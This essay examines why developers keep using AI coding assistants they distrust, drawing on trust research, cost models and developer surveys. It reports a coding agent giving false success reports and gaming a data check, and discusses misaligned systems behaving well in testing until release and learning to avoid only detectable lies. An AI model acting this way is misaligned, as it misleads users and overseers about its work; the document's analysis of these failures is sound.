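# Why people keep using AI tools they distrust, and what this means for market pressure on flawed systems

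## The difference between using an AI tool and trusting it

AI assistants are programs that answer questions, draft documents or write software on request. Most run on large language models, which learn statistical patterns from huge collections of text and use them to generate new text. Many of the programmers, doctors, lawyers and office workers who use these assistants every day say they do not trust the output and often find mistakes in it, yet they keep using the assistants. This interests people who study AI safety because of a common argument that nobody will pay for AI that misbehaves, so companies will have to fix serious flaws before they can sell anything. Customers who pay every month for a tool they describe as often wrong are an imperfect test of that argument.

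In *I Spent 140 Sessions Using Claude Code*, the software developer Adam Taylor describes being such a customer. He had been paying $200 a month for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming assistant. In session 114 he used it for a database migration, and it reported that all seven files had gone in with zero errors. Taylor checked the log of what the tool had actually run. One file had never gone in, and the tool had never read the error log, so it had no basis for reporting zero errors. Over the next several weeks he collected sixteen recurring kinds of discrepancy between the tool's reports and the log. He still uses Claude Code every day and still thinks it writes better code than anything else on the market.

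Scott Spence, in *Working with Claude Code! The Honest Version*, writes from much the same position. He leads a team on a large codebase, where he has worked with AI assistants for two years, and uses them for every task, including 28 pull requests (proposed changes to the code) in one October. He calls the tool "often wrong, surprisingly productive" and checks everything, because he can't trust it to understand his code. Both bloggers chose to write about their frustrations, so their accounts can't show how common this attitude is, but they do show in detail how someone can distrust a tool and keep using it without contradiction.

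### Trust, reliance and verification

Researchers who study how people work with machines distinguished trust from reliance well before assistants built on large language models existed. *Trust in automation*, a 2004 review by Lee and See in *Human Factors*, defines trust as an attitude in which a person expects an agent, human or machine, to help them reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they stand to lose something. It treats reliance as a behaviour. The review connects the two using a model from the psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs about the machine shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action if circumstances allow.

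On this account, trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it, because other things can get in the way at each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that switching it on takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in their own skill also matter.

Lee and See write that people tend to rely on automation they trust and reject automation they don't, and most of the failures they discuss follow this pattern. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. This is misuse, meaning reliance that the machine does not merit. Some operators in paper mills rejected automated controllers and lost the benefits, which is disuse. Taylor's case is neither misuse nor disuse, and he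 would have cancelled if he had followed the pattern.

Lee and See's notion of specificity partly explains why he hasn't. A person can trust one function of a machine and distrust another, and Taylor trusts the code but distrusts the tool's statements about what it has done. His distrust is also well calibrated, in Lee and See's sense that it matches what the machine can do. Someone who says "I don't trust it" can sound as if they are rejecting the whole product when they mean something closer to knowing which parts to check.

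*Trust Us*, a later paper, compares Lee and See's definition of trust as an attitude with a rival definition of trust as an intention, a willingness to make oneself vulnerable. It connects the two by proposing that people weigh the attitude against the perceived risk to form an intention to rely. On this model, a little trust is enough when little is at stake, and a developer who can undo a bad change in seconds often has little at stake at any one step. Whether the tool is worth using depends on how much time it saves and how much work it takes to check its output.

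Verification means examining an output before acting on it. This habit needs its own term because it can change while trust and reliance stay the same. Lee and See observe that trust takes the place of supervision when nobody can watch directly, so people who lack trust should supervise more. These two developers do. Spence makes the tool explain what it is about to do before it changes any code, and stops it if the explanation is vague. Taylor wrote a small program that rereads every file after the tool has edited it, and in its first two days the program caught two edits that had silently gone wrong. But a tired person can distrust a tool, say so when asked, and still accept its output unread. A mistake that gets past the user's checks and takes effect is called an escaped error, and these errors cause most of the harm.

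Questionnaires about trust usually measure whether respondents say they believe the output is accurate or safe to act on. This is narrower than the attitude Lee and See call trust, and it doesn't show whether respondents check the output.

### Errors and misbehaviour

"Often wrong" covers several kinds of failure. One is hallucination, in which a language model presents a false statement, such as an invented source, as fact. Taylor encountered a minor one when Claude Code gave the number of columns in a database table as 32. The table had 35, which a query taking a tenth of a second would have shown.

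Other failures are specific to coding agents. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) defines these as systems in which a language model writes code and tools then compile, run or test that code in a loop. Such an agent edits files, runs commands and works through a task in several steps, so it also reports on its own work. A false success report is a claim that work is done or tested when it isn't, like the message about the seven files. Test gaming means making the tests pass without solving the problem the tests were meant to check, for instance by writing the expected answer straight into the program. In a similar case that Taylor describes, the tool copied 60,000 database rows and then ran a check that would have passed whatever had happened to the data.

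A different charge against an AI system is that it is misaligned, meaning that it pursues something other than what its developers or users intend. Joseph Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, an analysis written at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, distinguishes misalignment from incompetence. If a system built to make money on the stock market loses money because it misjudged a share price, its behaviour is unintended but not misaligned, because it was still trying to make money. Misaligned behaviour is competent but aims at the wrong thing. Carlsmith compares incompetence to an employee giving a bad presentation, and misalignment to an employee stealing from the company.

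He admits that he has no rigorous way to decide which failures come from a system's objectives, and Taylor's migration shows the difficulty. Perhaps the model lost track of the seventh file and wrote the kind of sentence that usually follows a migration. That would be an honest error, if the phrase fits a machine. Or perhaps training rewarded cheerful reports because people liked reading them, and the system now produces them whether or not the work is finished. That would be closer to misalignment, although it requires no plan or ill will. We can't tell from the log which explanation is right, and the effect on the customer is the same either way.

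To misbehave deliberately in the full sense, a system would have to pursue an aim its developers didn't intend, anticipate what people will check, and act against their wishes where they won't look. Carlsmith is mainly concerned with future systems of this kind that can plan, understand their own situation and outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power.

### Whether buyers filter out flawed systems

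The optimistic position is that flawed AI systems won't reach the market, or won't last there. At a press event in Paris in June 2023, Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, called the idea of AI as a grave threat to humanity preposterous and said that "if you realize it's not safe, you just don't build it" (Fortune, 2023). The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argues more carefully for a related view. It predicts that people and organisations will keep control of advanced AI, and that controlling AI will make up a growing share of people's work. It treats accidents and misalignment as problems like those other technologies have posed.

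Carlsmith gives the clearest statement of the argument that buyers will reject flawed systems, though he doesn't think this pressure is enough. If engineers couldn't build planes that reliably stay in the air, he writes, we would expect people to avoid flying rather than die in crashes all the time. If nobody can give a house-cleaning robot the right objectives, it probably won't sell, so it won't harm anyone's cats. Failures after the sale are expensive too. He cites an estimate that the 737 MAX crashes cost Boeing about $20 billion directly, plus tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

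The Boeing figures give this argument serious support, but they also show that the penalty came only after airlines had bought the aircraft and people had died in it. The penalty depends on whom the public blames. For the first several decades of motoring, the public held drivers responsible for safety, and carmakers had a strong commercial reason to build safer cars only once people began to hold them responsible instead. A developer who is expected to check every line an AI assistant writes is in roughly the same position as those early drivers.

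Carlsmith concedes to the optimists that nobody will knowingly release an obviously useless system. He worries about systems that are both useful and misaligned. A company has to decide whether to release a system based on how it behaves in testing, and the more useful it proves there, the harder it is not to release. But good behaviour in testing doesn't establish that the system will behave well in every situation after release, especially when nobody understands its inner workings. A capable system with aims of its own would even have a reason to behave well until its release.

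The company might also suspect the flaw and release the system anyway. Profits can come before the trouble does. Managers may expect to contain any problems, or fear that a competitor is about to release something similar. Much of the damage would also fall on people outside the company. As more companies become able to build such systems, it becomes more likely that at least one of them is careless.

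Carlsmith uses a thought experiment to illustrate why people would use AI they distrust. Scientists breed chimpanzees that are much cleverer than humans and will design vaccines or plan election campaigns in return for food and entertainment. Everybody knows that the chimpanzees don't care about being helpful and would seize power if it got them more food. Carlsmith thinks people would use them anyway, because anyone who refused would lose the election or fall behind in business.

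The story is persuasive about temptation but less so about outcomes, as he more or less concedes. Drug companies also compete to be first, but this hasn't led to a race to the bottom on safety, possibly because market forces, regulation and legal liability have together raised the minimum standard. He considers it an empirical question how far the same will hold for AI.

So the two positions overlap more than their slogans suggest. One contributor to *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation*, a discussion of LeCun's views on the web forum LessWrong, thought the real disagreement was about how much warning people would get and how reliably a company like Meta would stop if it found no good way to make its AI safe. Similar considerations apply to buyers, who can reject a flaw they notice in time and have most reason to do so when they bear the consequences themselves. Taylor noticed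 the flaws in time and bore the consequences, but he kept using the product. His case counts against the claim that customers abandon any product that doesn't do what they want, but it is consistent with the milder claim that they leave once the flaws outweigh the product's benefits.

### How customers put pressure on a vendor

Market discipline is the pressure on a vendor to fix flaws because customers complain, pay less or leave. Leaving is known as exit, and staying to complain is known as voice. Taylor used voice. He filed all sixteen patterns as reports on GitHub, the site where developers share code and report faults. He also found another complaint there, with 874 approving votes, that the tool had apologised for a bug, described the right fix and then not applied it. Spence partly exits, by using his ordinary code editor instead for tasks such as renaming a variable across fifty files.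 If he pays for a subscription to the AI tool, it continues.

Both men also repair the product themselves. Taylor's file-checking program builds on a fix that another user had offered to Anthropic, which the company had not adopted when Taylor wrote. Each repair makes the tool easier to live with, so they are less likely to leave, and the vendor keeps their money despite their complaints.

No single kind of evidence shows how much market pressure remains on flawed AI tools. Surveys record what many people say about trust, but someone who claims to check everything may not. Experiments can expose that gap because the researcher knows where the errors are and can count how many participants miss, though participants usually have little to lose by missing one. Court files and professional records contain missed errors that had real consequences, but omit errors that somebody caught in time or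 that nobody ever noticed. Workplace logs measure use, but can't by themselves show whether workers use a tool by choice or because their employer requires or rewards it. Sales figures are the closest measure of whether customers leave, although customers also come and go over price. Vendors' own documents may disclose faults that no customer could find, but vendors choose what to disclose and have a product to sell. Older error-prone tools such as spreadsheets have a much longer record, which applies to AI tools only by analogy.

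Nearly all of this evidence concerns ordinary errors, so it is only indirect evidence about whether people would tolerate dangerous misalignment, and it may exaggerate how much they would accept. Airline passengers put up with late departures for years, but they would be less patient with crashes. Taylor lost some hours, found the cause in a log and fixed the problem. Someone who forgives a missing database file might still refuse to use a system that had tried to take control of his servers.

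Customers can only punish the failures they detect, so market pressure may look like a stronger check on flawed systems than it is. In a footnote, Carlsmith declines to count false statements by GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model, as a warning of the most worrying kinds of misalignment, because those require a system that can tell a test from real use. He also points out that penalising a system for lying may train it to avoid only the lies that people would catch. Customers' complaints could similarly push a vendor to fix only the failures that customers notice.

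## Why a person may sensibly use a tool they distrust

A tool that is wrong two times in five can still save its user time, as long as the user can spot the mistakes quickly. Suppose a task takes 60 minutes by hand. With an AI assistant, the user spends 10 minutes writing instructions and 15 checking the output. If the output is wrong, they throw it away and do the task by hand after all. If p is the chance that the output is correct, the expected time in minutes is

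25 + 60(1 − p)

This is less than 60 when p is above about 42%. At an error rate of 40%, the expected time is 49 minutes, so the user saves an average of 11 minutes per task. That user could truthfully say in a survey that the tool is often wrong and that they would never act on its output without reading it first. Taylor and Spence, the developers who check what Claude Code gives them, are in roughly this position.

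The result depends heavily on how long it takes to check the output. If the check took 40 minutes instead of 15, the output would have to be correct 83% of the time for the tool to be worth using. Even a perfect tool would take 25 minutes, because the user still has to write the instructions and read the output.

Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI did the same calculation for *GDPval*, a set of test tasks from 44 occupations. Experts needed an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. The researchers assumed that an expert tries the model once and does the whole job by hand if the result isn't better than a human expert's version. GPT-4o, whose work won 12.5% of these comparisons, would have slowed the experts down. GPT-5 won 39% and would have made them about 1.12 times as fast. On these figures, a model saves time if it wins more than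 about 28% of comparisons, so an expert can benefit from using a model whose work usually loses.

GPT-5's work could lose to the human version and still be usable, though. When other experts reviewed the losing work, their most common verdict was that it was acceptable but weaker. They also judged roughly 3% of the failures catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and advice to commit fraud. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that their time savings leave out the damage from such mistakes.

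*From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of AI adoption in information systems and security work, also counts the time spent checking and correcting. In its analysis, accuracy and the cost of fixing errors matter more than the price of the AI model. But it assumes that the finished work matches human quality, and so, in effect, that the AI's extra errors never reach anyone.

### When errors get past the check

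Suppose instead that the user's check misses one error in ten, and that each missed error does harm worth 600 minutes. The tool is still wrong in 40% of tasks, so the user catches an error in 36% and misses one in 4%. Instructing and checking take 25 minutes, redoing the tasks with caught errors adds an average of 21.6, and the missed errors add 24. The total is 70.6 minutes, so a user who bears all of it should do the task by hand.

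Many users don't bear all of the harm. If the user bears a tenth of it, and the rest falls on a client or on whoever inherits the code, the user's expected time drops to 49 minutes and they keep using the tool. The total for everyone affected is still 70.6 minutes. The user breaks even when they bear about 56% of the harm.

*Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an independent researcher's paper on measuring the time AI saves, generalizes this calculation. Dividing the minutes saved per task by the number of extra errors that escape per task gives the most time an escaped error can lose before the tool stops saving time overall. In the example, the user saves 13.4 minutes per task before counting any harm and lets through 0.04 extra errors, so the limit is 335 minutes, or about 56% of 600. Only extra errors count because people also make mistakes by hand. If just under 3% of tasks done by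 hand contained an equally harmful mistake, the tool would break even for someone who bore all the harm.

In the example, a user who bears a tenth of the harm loses 60 minutes to a missed error, the same as they would lose by catching it and redoing the work. They therefore gain nothing from the 15-minute check, and skipping it cuts their expected time from 49 minutes to 34.

| Share of the harm the user bears | By hand | AI with a check | AI without a check |
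|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 60 | 70.6 | 250 |
| Half | 60 | 58.6 | 130 |
| A tenth | 60 | 49 | 34 |

*Expected cost to the user, in minutes per task.*

In this example, a user who bears less than about 17% of the harm is better off using the tool without checking its work. A user who bears between 17% and 56% is better off using it and checking, and one who bears more than that is better off working by hand. Counting all the harm, unchecked work uses up 250 minutes per task, more than four times as much as working by hand, even though the tool nearly halves the workload the user sees.

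*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds similar jumps in a more general model, where a worker decides whether to hand a task to AI and how hard to check the result, while the employer has its own gains and losses from the outcome. A tiny difference in checking skill can switch the worker's best choice from careful checking to none. Workers can delegate more than is good for their employer without being lazy or mistaken about the tool. A more accurate AI can even make some workers less valuable to their employer, because it gives them less reason to check. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) predicts that this problem will grow as AI work gets cheaper while human checking stays slow, until it is "privately rational" for firms to deploy systems that nobody has verified.

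By Lijo's formula, checking is worthwhile only while the tool's error rate is above κ/(c − R), where κ is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, c is the loss from an error that escapes, and R is the time it takes to repair one before it does. If κ is 5 minutes, R is 10 and c is equivalent to 600, the threshold is about 0.85%. Someone who bears only a tenth of c would stop checking once the error rate fell to 10%.

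In the same model, as long as the tool's error rate stays above the threshold, a worker who checks the right amount will check less when the tool improves, and the share of tasks with a missed error stays the same. The customer gets faster work and may well be delighted, but the people downstream receive as many errors per task as before. This result holds exactly only if the chance of finding an error rises with checking time along a particular curve. Lijo finds that under other assumptions it holds only loosely or fails.

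Use therefore reflects the losses that users notice and bear themselves. Heavy use is good evidence that a tool seems worthwhile to its users, but much weaker evidence that it is worthwhile once we count everyone else's losses. *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the costs of checking AI output and correcting decisions based on it are spread so thinly that they are hard to price, which also makes them easy to leave out of the count.

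### The Technology Acceptance Model

In information systems research, Davis (1989), in *Perceived Usefulness, Perceived Ease of Use, and User Acceptance of Information Technology*, explained the use of workplace software by two beliefs. According to *Technology Acceptance Model*, an encyclopedia chapter on the theory, Davis defined perceived usefulness as how far a person believes a system "would enhance his or her job performance", and perceived ease of use as how far they believe using it would take no effort.

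In both of Davis's studies, usefulness correlated more strongly with use than ease did, although the correlations for ease were also sizeable, at 0.45 with current use and 0.59 with future use. Davis's regressions suggested that ease increases use largely by making a system seem more useful. That fits the 15-minute check, which bothers the user mainly because it reduces the time saved.

Davis's theory explains people's use of a tool by how useful and easy to use they believe it is. Neither belief is about accuracy or trust, so the theory can readily explain why someone relies on a tool they distrust. The evidence is limited because people who already use a system may overstate its usefulness, and the early studies relied on users' own reports of how much they used it. A later test, *Empirical Evaluation of the Revised Technology Acceptance Model*, measured actual use of an e-mail system instead.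 *Developer Experiences with Cursor AI-native IDE* (Xue, Uddin and Wang, 2026) cites an extension of the theory to AI coding assistants, by Pan and colleagues, in which usefulness and ease of use affect adoption through trust and perceived risk.

Davis's definition leaves out other people's job performance. Two tools could seem equally useful to their users but do very different amounts of damage to others.

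### Why unhappy users may stay

Users who notice a flaw and are harmed by it can complain or leave. But leaving only helps if a better tool is available, and rival AI models seem to share many flaws. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with the one-third expected from random guessing. More accurate models had more closely matched errors, even when they came from different companies. One-third is probably too low a baseline because some wrong answers are more tempting than others, but that doesn't obviously explain why better models agree more.

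*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, and suggests overlapping training data as one cause. The correlations are weaker evidence of this than they look, because forecasters who answered 50% to every question would have perfectly correlated errors even if all they shared was a lack of knowledge.

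For a customer thinking of switching to a rival, the number of mistakes the rival makes matters more than whether they are the same mistakes. Shared mistakes matter more to someone who hopes to use one model to check another, since both may miss the same error.

Even a better rival may not be worth switching to. If its error rate were 35% instead of 40%, the user who bears a tenth of the harm would save three minutes per task. If learning the new tool and moving their work across took ten hours, they would need 200 tasks to get that time back, and a third product might be ahead by then.

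Xue and colleagues studied 14,714 posts on the official forum of Cursor, a code editor built around AI. About 45% of the posts were negative, yet the share written by people who called Cursor their main editor rose from 13% in late 2023 to 26.6% in late 2025. In posts comparing Cursor with VS Code, a widely used conventional editor, people cared a good deal about keeping their extensions and their usual way of working. These findings are consistent with switching editors being difficult, but they can't establish that it is. The percentages are of posts rather than customers, people go to a support forum when something breaks, and users who have left mostly stop posting.

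Competition can also keep firms using AI that harms them all. Imagine two firms that each do the 60-minute task many times. A firm that uses AI saves 13.4 minutes per task and causes 24 minutes of expected harm through escaped errors. Suppose this harm falls equally on both firms, perhaps because they build on shared software, or because a client who receives bad work stops trusting the whole trade. The table gives each firm's gain or loss in minutes per task, compared with both firms working by hand.

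| | Firm B works by hand | Firm B uses AI |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm A works by hand** | A: 0, B: 0 | A: −12, B: +1.4 |
| **Firm A uses AI** | A: +1.4, B: −12 | A: −10.6, B: −10.6 |

A does better by using AI whatever B does, and the same is true for B. But when both use it, both end up 10.6 minutes worse off than if neither had, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. If the faster firm can also cut its prices and take the slower one's customers, a firm has even more to lose by abstaining.

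Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, prove that competing firms can automate more jobs than is good for any of them. A firm that replaces its workers keeps all of the savings, but those workers then spend less, and the lost sales are spread across every firm in the market. If every task is equally easy to automate, each firm replaces its whole workforce, although restraint would have raised all their profits. No voluntary agreement holds, because each firm gains by breaking it. More competition makes the problem worse, while a monopolist would avoid it because it would bear the whole loss itself. This is a reason to doubt that competition alone will discipline AI use, although the model covers lost demand and not AI errors. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) describes a similar trap for individuals, who would all prefer less AI use but keep it up to avoid falling behind one another.

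The dilemma disappears if outsiders bear the harm. Each firm then gains 13.4 minutes by using AI whatever its rival does, and neither has a reason to want a rule against it. In any single round of the game in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), two unsafe players likewise do better than two safe ones. Restraint becomes better for both only when the risk they build up for themselves over repeated rounds can exceed about 13%. Firms caught in the dilemma might therefore welcome a rule that bound them both, but firms that pass the harm on to outsiders would probably fight it.

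*AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) applies similar reasoning to AI agents that are themselves misaligned. It is a theoretical paper from the Bank for International Settlements and gives the author's own views. In its model, agents divert computing power from useful work to raising a score, for instance by gaming a test. Market prices limit this to some extent, because an additional unit of useful work is worth more when such work is scarcer. But diversion also raises the risk of a loss that hits every firm, and each investor treats that risk as unaffected by their own decisions. Under certain conditions firms then invest too much in AI, although in a version of the model with two industries, one of them can receive too little investment.

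### Where the calculation could go wrong

The user needs to know roughly how often the tool is wrong. Someone who thinks it is wrong 40% of the time, when the true figure is 70%, expects to save 11 minutes but loses 7, before counting any errors that get past the check. This mistake is easy to make because users can't count the errors they miss. If a tool is wrong 40% of the time and the check catches half of the errors, it will seem wrong only 20% of the time.

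Lijo tested how a false belief about the error rate affects checking, though on an AI reviewer rather than on people. A Claude model checked short financial briefs of nine figures each, and its instructions assigned a number of minutes to each check and to each missed error. In the main comparison, 30% of the briefs contained a wrong figure. When Lijo told the reviewer the true rate, it let no wrong figures through. When Lijo told it the rate was 3%, it checked about seven fewer figures per brief and let a wrong one through in 22.5% of briefs. By the values in its instructions, this saved 21 minutes of checking per brief and caused 135 minutes of harm. A reviewer that follows such values isn't much like a tired accountant, so the result mostly shows that a false belief about the error rate can lead to too little checking.

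Lijo's model also gives a reason to err on the side of distrust. When errors are common enough, a person who underestimates the error rate tenfold loses 6.7 times κ, the average time it takes to find an error, compared with 1.4 times κ for a person who overestimates the rate tenfold.

People also skip checks because the last twenty outputs were fine. A user who bears half the harm gains only 1.4 minutes per task by using the tool and checking properly, and loses that gain by skipping the check on one task in fifty.

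Assuming that every escaped error wastes 600 minutes also ignores rare disasters. If one escaped error in a hundred wasted 60,000 minutes, the average loss would roughly double, but someone who had only met ordinary errors would have no reason to revise their estimate.

Some findings would count against the model as a whole. It can't explain why people who bear the consequences of a tool's errors would choose to keep using it after timing themselves and finding that it slows them down. It also predicts that people who answer for their own mistakes will check more, or use AI less, than people who can pass the damage on. If the two groups behaved alike in otherwise similar work, something other than this calculation would explain why they keep using AI, perhaps habit or the fact that checking a draft is less tiring than writing one.

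## What developer surveys show

Surveys can suggest how many other programmers share Taylor and Spence's attitude. The best-known survey comes from Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer website for programmers, which has asked about AI tools every year since 2023. In 2025, 84% of respondents used AI tools or planned to, while 46% distrusted the accuracy of the output, up from 31% a year earlier. In 2026, Stack Overflow announced that 87% of respondents had some trust in AI output. Changes in who answered the question or how the survey worded it account for much of both swings, so programmers probably didn't change their minds as much as the figures suggest in either year.

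### Use and trust from 2023 to 2025

According to Stack Overflow's *Hype or not?* (2023), 44% of respondents used AI tools in 2023 and another 26% planned to start soon. The share of current users rose to 62% in 2024 and 79% in 2025, when 47% of respondents used the tools daily.

Trust is harder to track over time because different groups answered the survey's question about the accuracy of AI output each year. In 2023, among people who used AI tools or planned to, 42% trusted the output at least somewhat, according to TechRepublic's *Stack Overflow's 2023 Developer Survey* (2023). In Stack Overflow's *2024 Developer Survey* (2024), 37,302 people answered the trust question, close to the number who said they currently used AI. A year later, Stack Overflow (2025) counted 33,244 answers about trust and 33,662 about use, so nearly all the non-users must have answered both questions.

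| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI tools now | 61.8% | 78.5% |
| Use them or plan to | 75.6% | 83.8% |
| Trust their accuracy | 43.0% | 32.7% |
| Distrust their accuracy | 30.4% | 45.7% |
| Who answered about trust | Apparently current users | Nearly everyone |

*Stack Overflow's results for all respondents. Its commentary gives the 2024 figure for distrust as 31%.*

People who have decided against AI tools are more likely to distrust them, so including non-users would raise the level of distrust even if no user had changed their mind. In 2025, 21.5% of respondents didn't use AI. If all of them distrusted its accuracy, the remaining distrusters made up 24.2% of respondents, or 31% of users, almost exactly the 2024 figure. If none of the non-users distrusted it, 58% of users did. The true figure lies between the two, and anyone could calculate it from the individual answers Stack Overflow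 publishes.

This calculation also gives a minimum for the pattern Taylor and Spence describe. At least 24% of all respondents in 2025 used AI tools while distrusting their accuracy, whatever the non-users thought. Around three in ten users distrusted the tools in 2024, and at least that share did in 2025. Trust among users probably fell too, since it was at most about 42% in 2025, but perhaps by only a point or so. Even a real fall needn't mean that anyone became disillusioned, because many of the 2025 users had not used the tools in 2024, and late adopters may be more sceptical from the start.

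The same problem affects the fall in favourable views of AI tools, from 72% of respondents in 2024 to 60% in 2025. The 2024 figure appears to cover only people who used AI or planned to. In 2025, 16.2% of respondents had no plans to use it. If none of them had a favourable view, 71% of the remaining respondents did, almost the same share as in 2024.

The 2024 survey already had a neutral answer to the trust question, and 27% of those who answered chose it ("neither trust nor distrust"). The difference between the 2024 and 2025 results therefore can't be due to a new neutral answer, though Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) says the 2025 survey introduced one and suggests this as another reason for caution.

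### Three trust figures for 2025

People quote both 33% and 29% as the share of developers who trusted AI output in the 2025 survey. The 33% figure combines the 3.1% who highly trusted it with the 29.6% who somewhat trusted it. The 29% figure comes from Stack Overflow's blog post announcing the results, *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), which put trust at 40% in previous years. The post probably counted only people who chose "somewhat trust", since they made up 40.3% in 2024 and 29.6% in 2025. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) gives both figures.

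The 2026 results page gives a third figure, 31%, for trust "last year". This may come from developers with more than ten years' experience, the only group in the 2025 tables that matches it, at 31.1%. It may also be the 31% who distrusted AI in 2024, copied by mistake. For all respondents in 2025, 33% is the figure to use.

The blog post also seems to have swapped two figures. In the results table, 66% of respondents complained of AI solutions that were "almost right, but not quite", and 45% said debugging AI-generated code took more time. The blog post gives 45% for the first and 66% for the second. Many people know the survey only through such posts and articles, so their errors spread easily.

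### The new question in 2026

The 2026 survey drew 30,903 responses, 14,304 of which included an answer about trust. Stack Overflow (2026) asked how much people trusted the output of AI tools or agents in their workflow, and no longer asked about accuracy. The answer options described when people trust the output.

| Answer | Respondents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Trust it when they can easily verify the output | 6,872 | 48.0% |
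| Trust it for many tasks, but not important work decisions | 2,329 | 16.3% |
| Trust it for low-risk work tasks only | 2,326 | 16.3% |
| Do not trust it for most work tasks | 1,754 | 12.3% |
| Trust it for many tasks, including important work decisions | 949 | 6.6% |
| Not sure, or do not use AI tools | 74 | 0.5% |

Stack Overflow gets 87% by adding up the four answers that begin with "I trust it", and calls this a huge increase from 31%. But a developer who checks every line because the tool is often wrong could truthfully choose the most popular answer, and might well have chosen "somewhat distrust" a year earlier. Lee and See define trust as an attitude in situations of uncertainty and vulnerability, and someone who relies only on what they can easily verify faces little of either.

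Without the two most restrictive of these answers, which limit trust to easily verified output or low-risk tasks, 3,278 people remain, or 22.9%. The 87% therefore depends largely on counting heavily qualified answers as trust. The lower figure doesn't prove that trust fell from 33%, because each person could give only one answer, and some who chose easy verification may also have trusted AI for many tasks.

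General attitudes to AI changed much less. The share of respondents with a favourable view rose from 60% to 62%, and the share with an unfavourable view from 20% to 21.5%. It would be strange for trust to nearly triple while these attitudes barely changed. The people answering may also have changed, since fewer than half of respondents answered the trust question and only 74 of them said they were unsure or didn't use AI.

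The answers about daily work fit this qualified trust. Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026) reports that 73% of people who use coding assistants or agents use them daily. When developing with AI, 67% of respondents use it to generate code in areas they know well, but only 20% use it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. A programmer can usually judge code in a familiar area quickly and undo a mistake before anyone else sees it, whereas a mistake on a live system reaches customers at once.

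Stack Overflow also asked how important it is that AI answers cite their sources, and 93% of respondents called it at least somewhat important. The results page presents this as evidence of how people verify AI answers, but respondents may value citations without opening them.

### More speed and more checking

JetBrains, a company that makes programming tools, surveyed 28,945 developers between May and July 2026 and published its report in November. *全球近 3 万开发者洞察* (2026), an article on the Chinese technology news site IT之家, reports that 96% of employed developers used at least one AI tool at work. Among regular users, 76% said they wrote code faster and 73% said they were more productive overall. But 58% of developers had to spend more time reviewing what AI produced, and 42% spent more time correcting or rewriting it.

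If the 76% and the 58% are shares of the same group, at least a third of that group were coding faster and reviewing more. This is what the calculation in the previous section would predict for a worthwhile but error-prone tool. The survey doesn't establish that these people were more productive overall, because it asked whether they felt more productive and didn't time them.

@IT's *「JavaScriptを抜いた」 10年かけて首位になった言語は？* (2026), an article on a Japanese technology site, reports that 60% of developers with one or two years' experience rated AI solutions as better than their own, compared with 47% of those with 16 years or more. A developer can rate a tool's solutions as better and still distrust it, if its rare mistakes are bad enough or hard enough to spot.

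JetBrains also has better evidence of a shift in attitudes than Stack Overflow's 87%, because it tracked the same tasks from one year to the next. According to @IT's *AIエージェントを使いこなす開発者ほど「人間は不要になる」 75％が実感する“雇用の激変”* (2026), the share of developers willing to leave writing application code to AI rose from 18% in mid-2025 to 50% a year later, and the share for writing tests rose from 55% to 75%. Developers had become more willing to delegate almost everything, but most still wanted a person involved in finding mistakes. Only 43% were willing to hand over code review completely, up from 33%, and 54% weren't yet ready to leave debugging to AI.

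Sonar, which sells tools for checking code, ran a smaller survey in October 2025 that received just over 1,100 responses, some from its own user community (Sonar, 2026). It found that 72% of developers who had tried AI coding tools used them every day. The survey also found that 96% of developers did not fully trust AI-generated code, while 48% said they always checked it before committing it (recording the change in the project's history).

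The 96% who don't fully trust AI and Stack Overflow's 87% who have some trust in it could easily describe the same people. Anyone who trusts AI output only when they can easily verify it belongs in both groups. "Not fully" is also a low bar for distrust, since many careful programmers wouldn't fully trust code written by their colleagues or themselves.

In Sonar's survey, at least 48% of respondents neither fully trusted the code nor always checked it, if the same people answered both questions. Some may sensibly skip the check on trivial changes. Others may be passing risks on to colleagues and customers, which can also make sense for them individually, as the previous section showed. A yes-or-no question about whether they always check can't distinguish between the two groups.

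### Whether people trust AI more because they use it

Ververs, Dadkhah and Prechelt (2026), in *How developers split roles among them and a coding agent*, examined how attitudes vary with use. They surveyed developers in August and September 2026 and kept 242 responses, 171 of them from people who used coding agents at least monthly. Their use index combined how long respondents had used AI tools with how often they used agents, and their trust index was based on respondents' agreement with four statements. The indexes had a correlation of 0.58, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one.

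The trust index measures more than trust. One of its four statements is that AI tools make the respondent more productive, which is closer to what Davis called usefulness. Another is that the respondent lets the tools do more as they gain experience, which is closer to reliance. A third, scored in reverse, is that the tools are over-hyped. Only the fourth mentions trust, and it sets a high standard: "For many tasks, I trust my AI tools more than I trust myself." Among agent users, 36% agreed with it and 47% disagreed, while 91% agreed that the tools made them more productive. When Ververs and colleagues looked at the trust statement separately, agreement still rose with use.

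Some 58% of agent users were concerned about becoming too reliant on AI, but here the level of concern was much the same among light and heavy users. Heavy users may therefore trust agents more without being more comfortable depending on them. Ververs and colleagues suspect that this worry reflects different views of where the profession is heading, and leave the question to later research.

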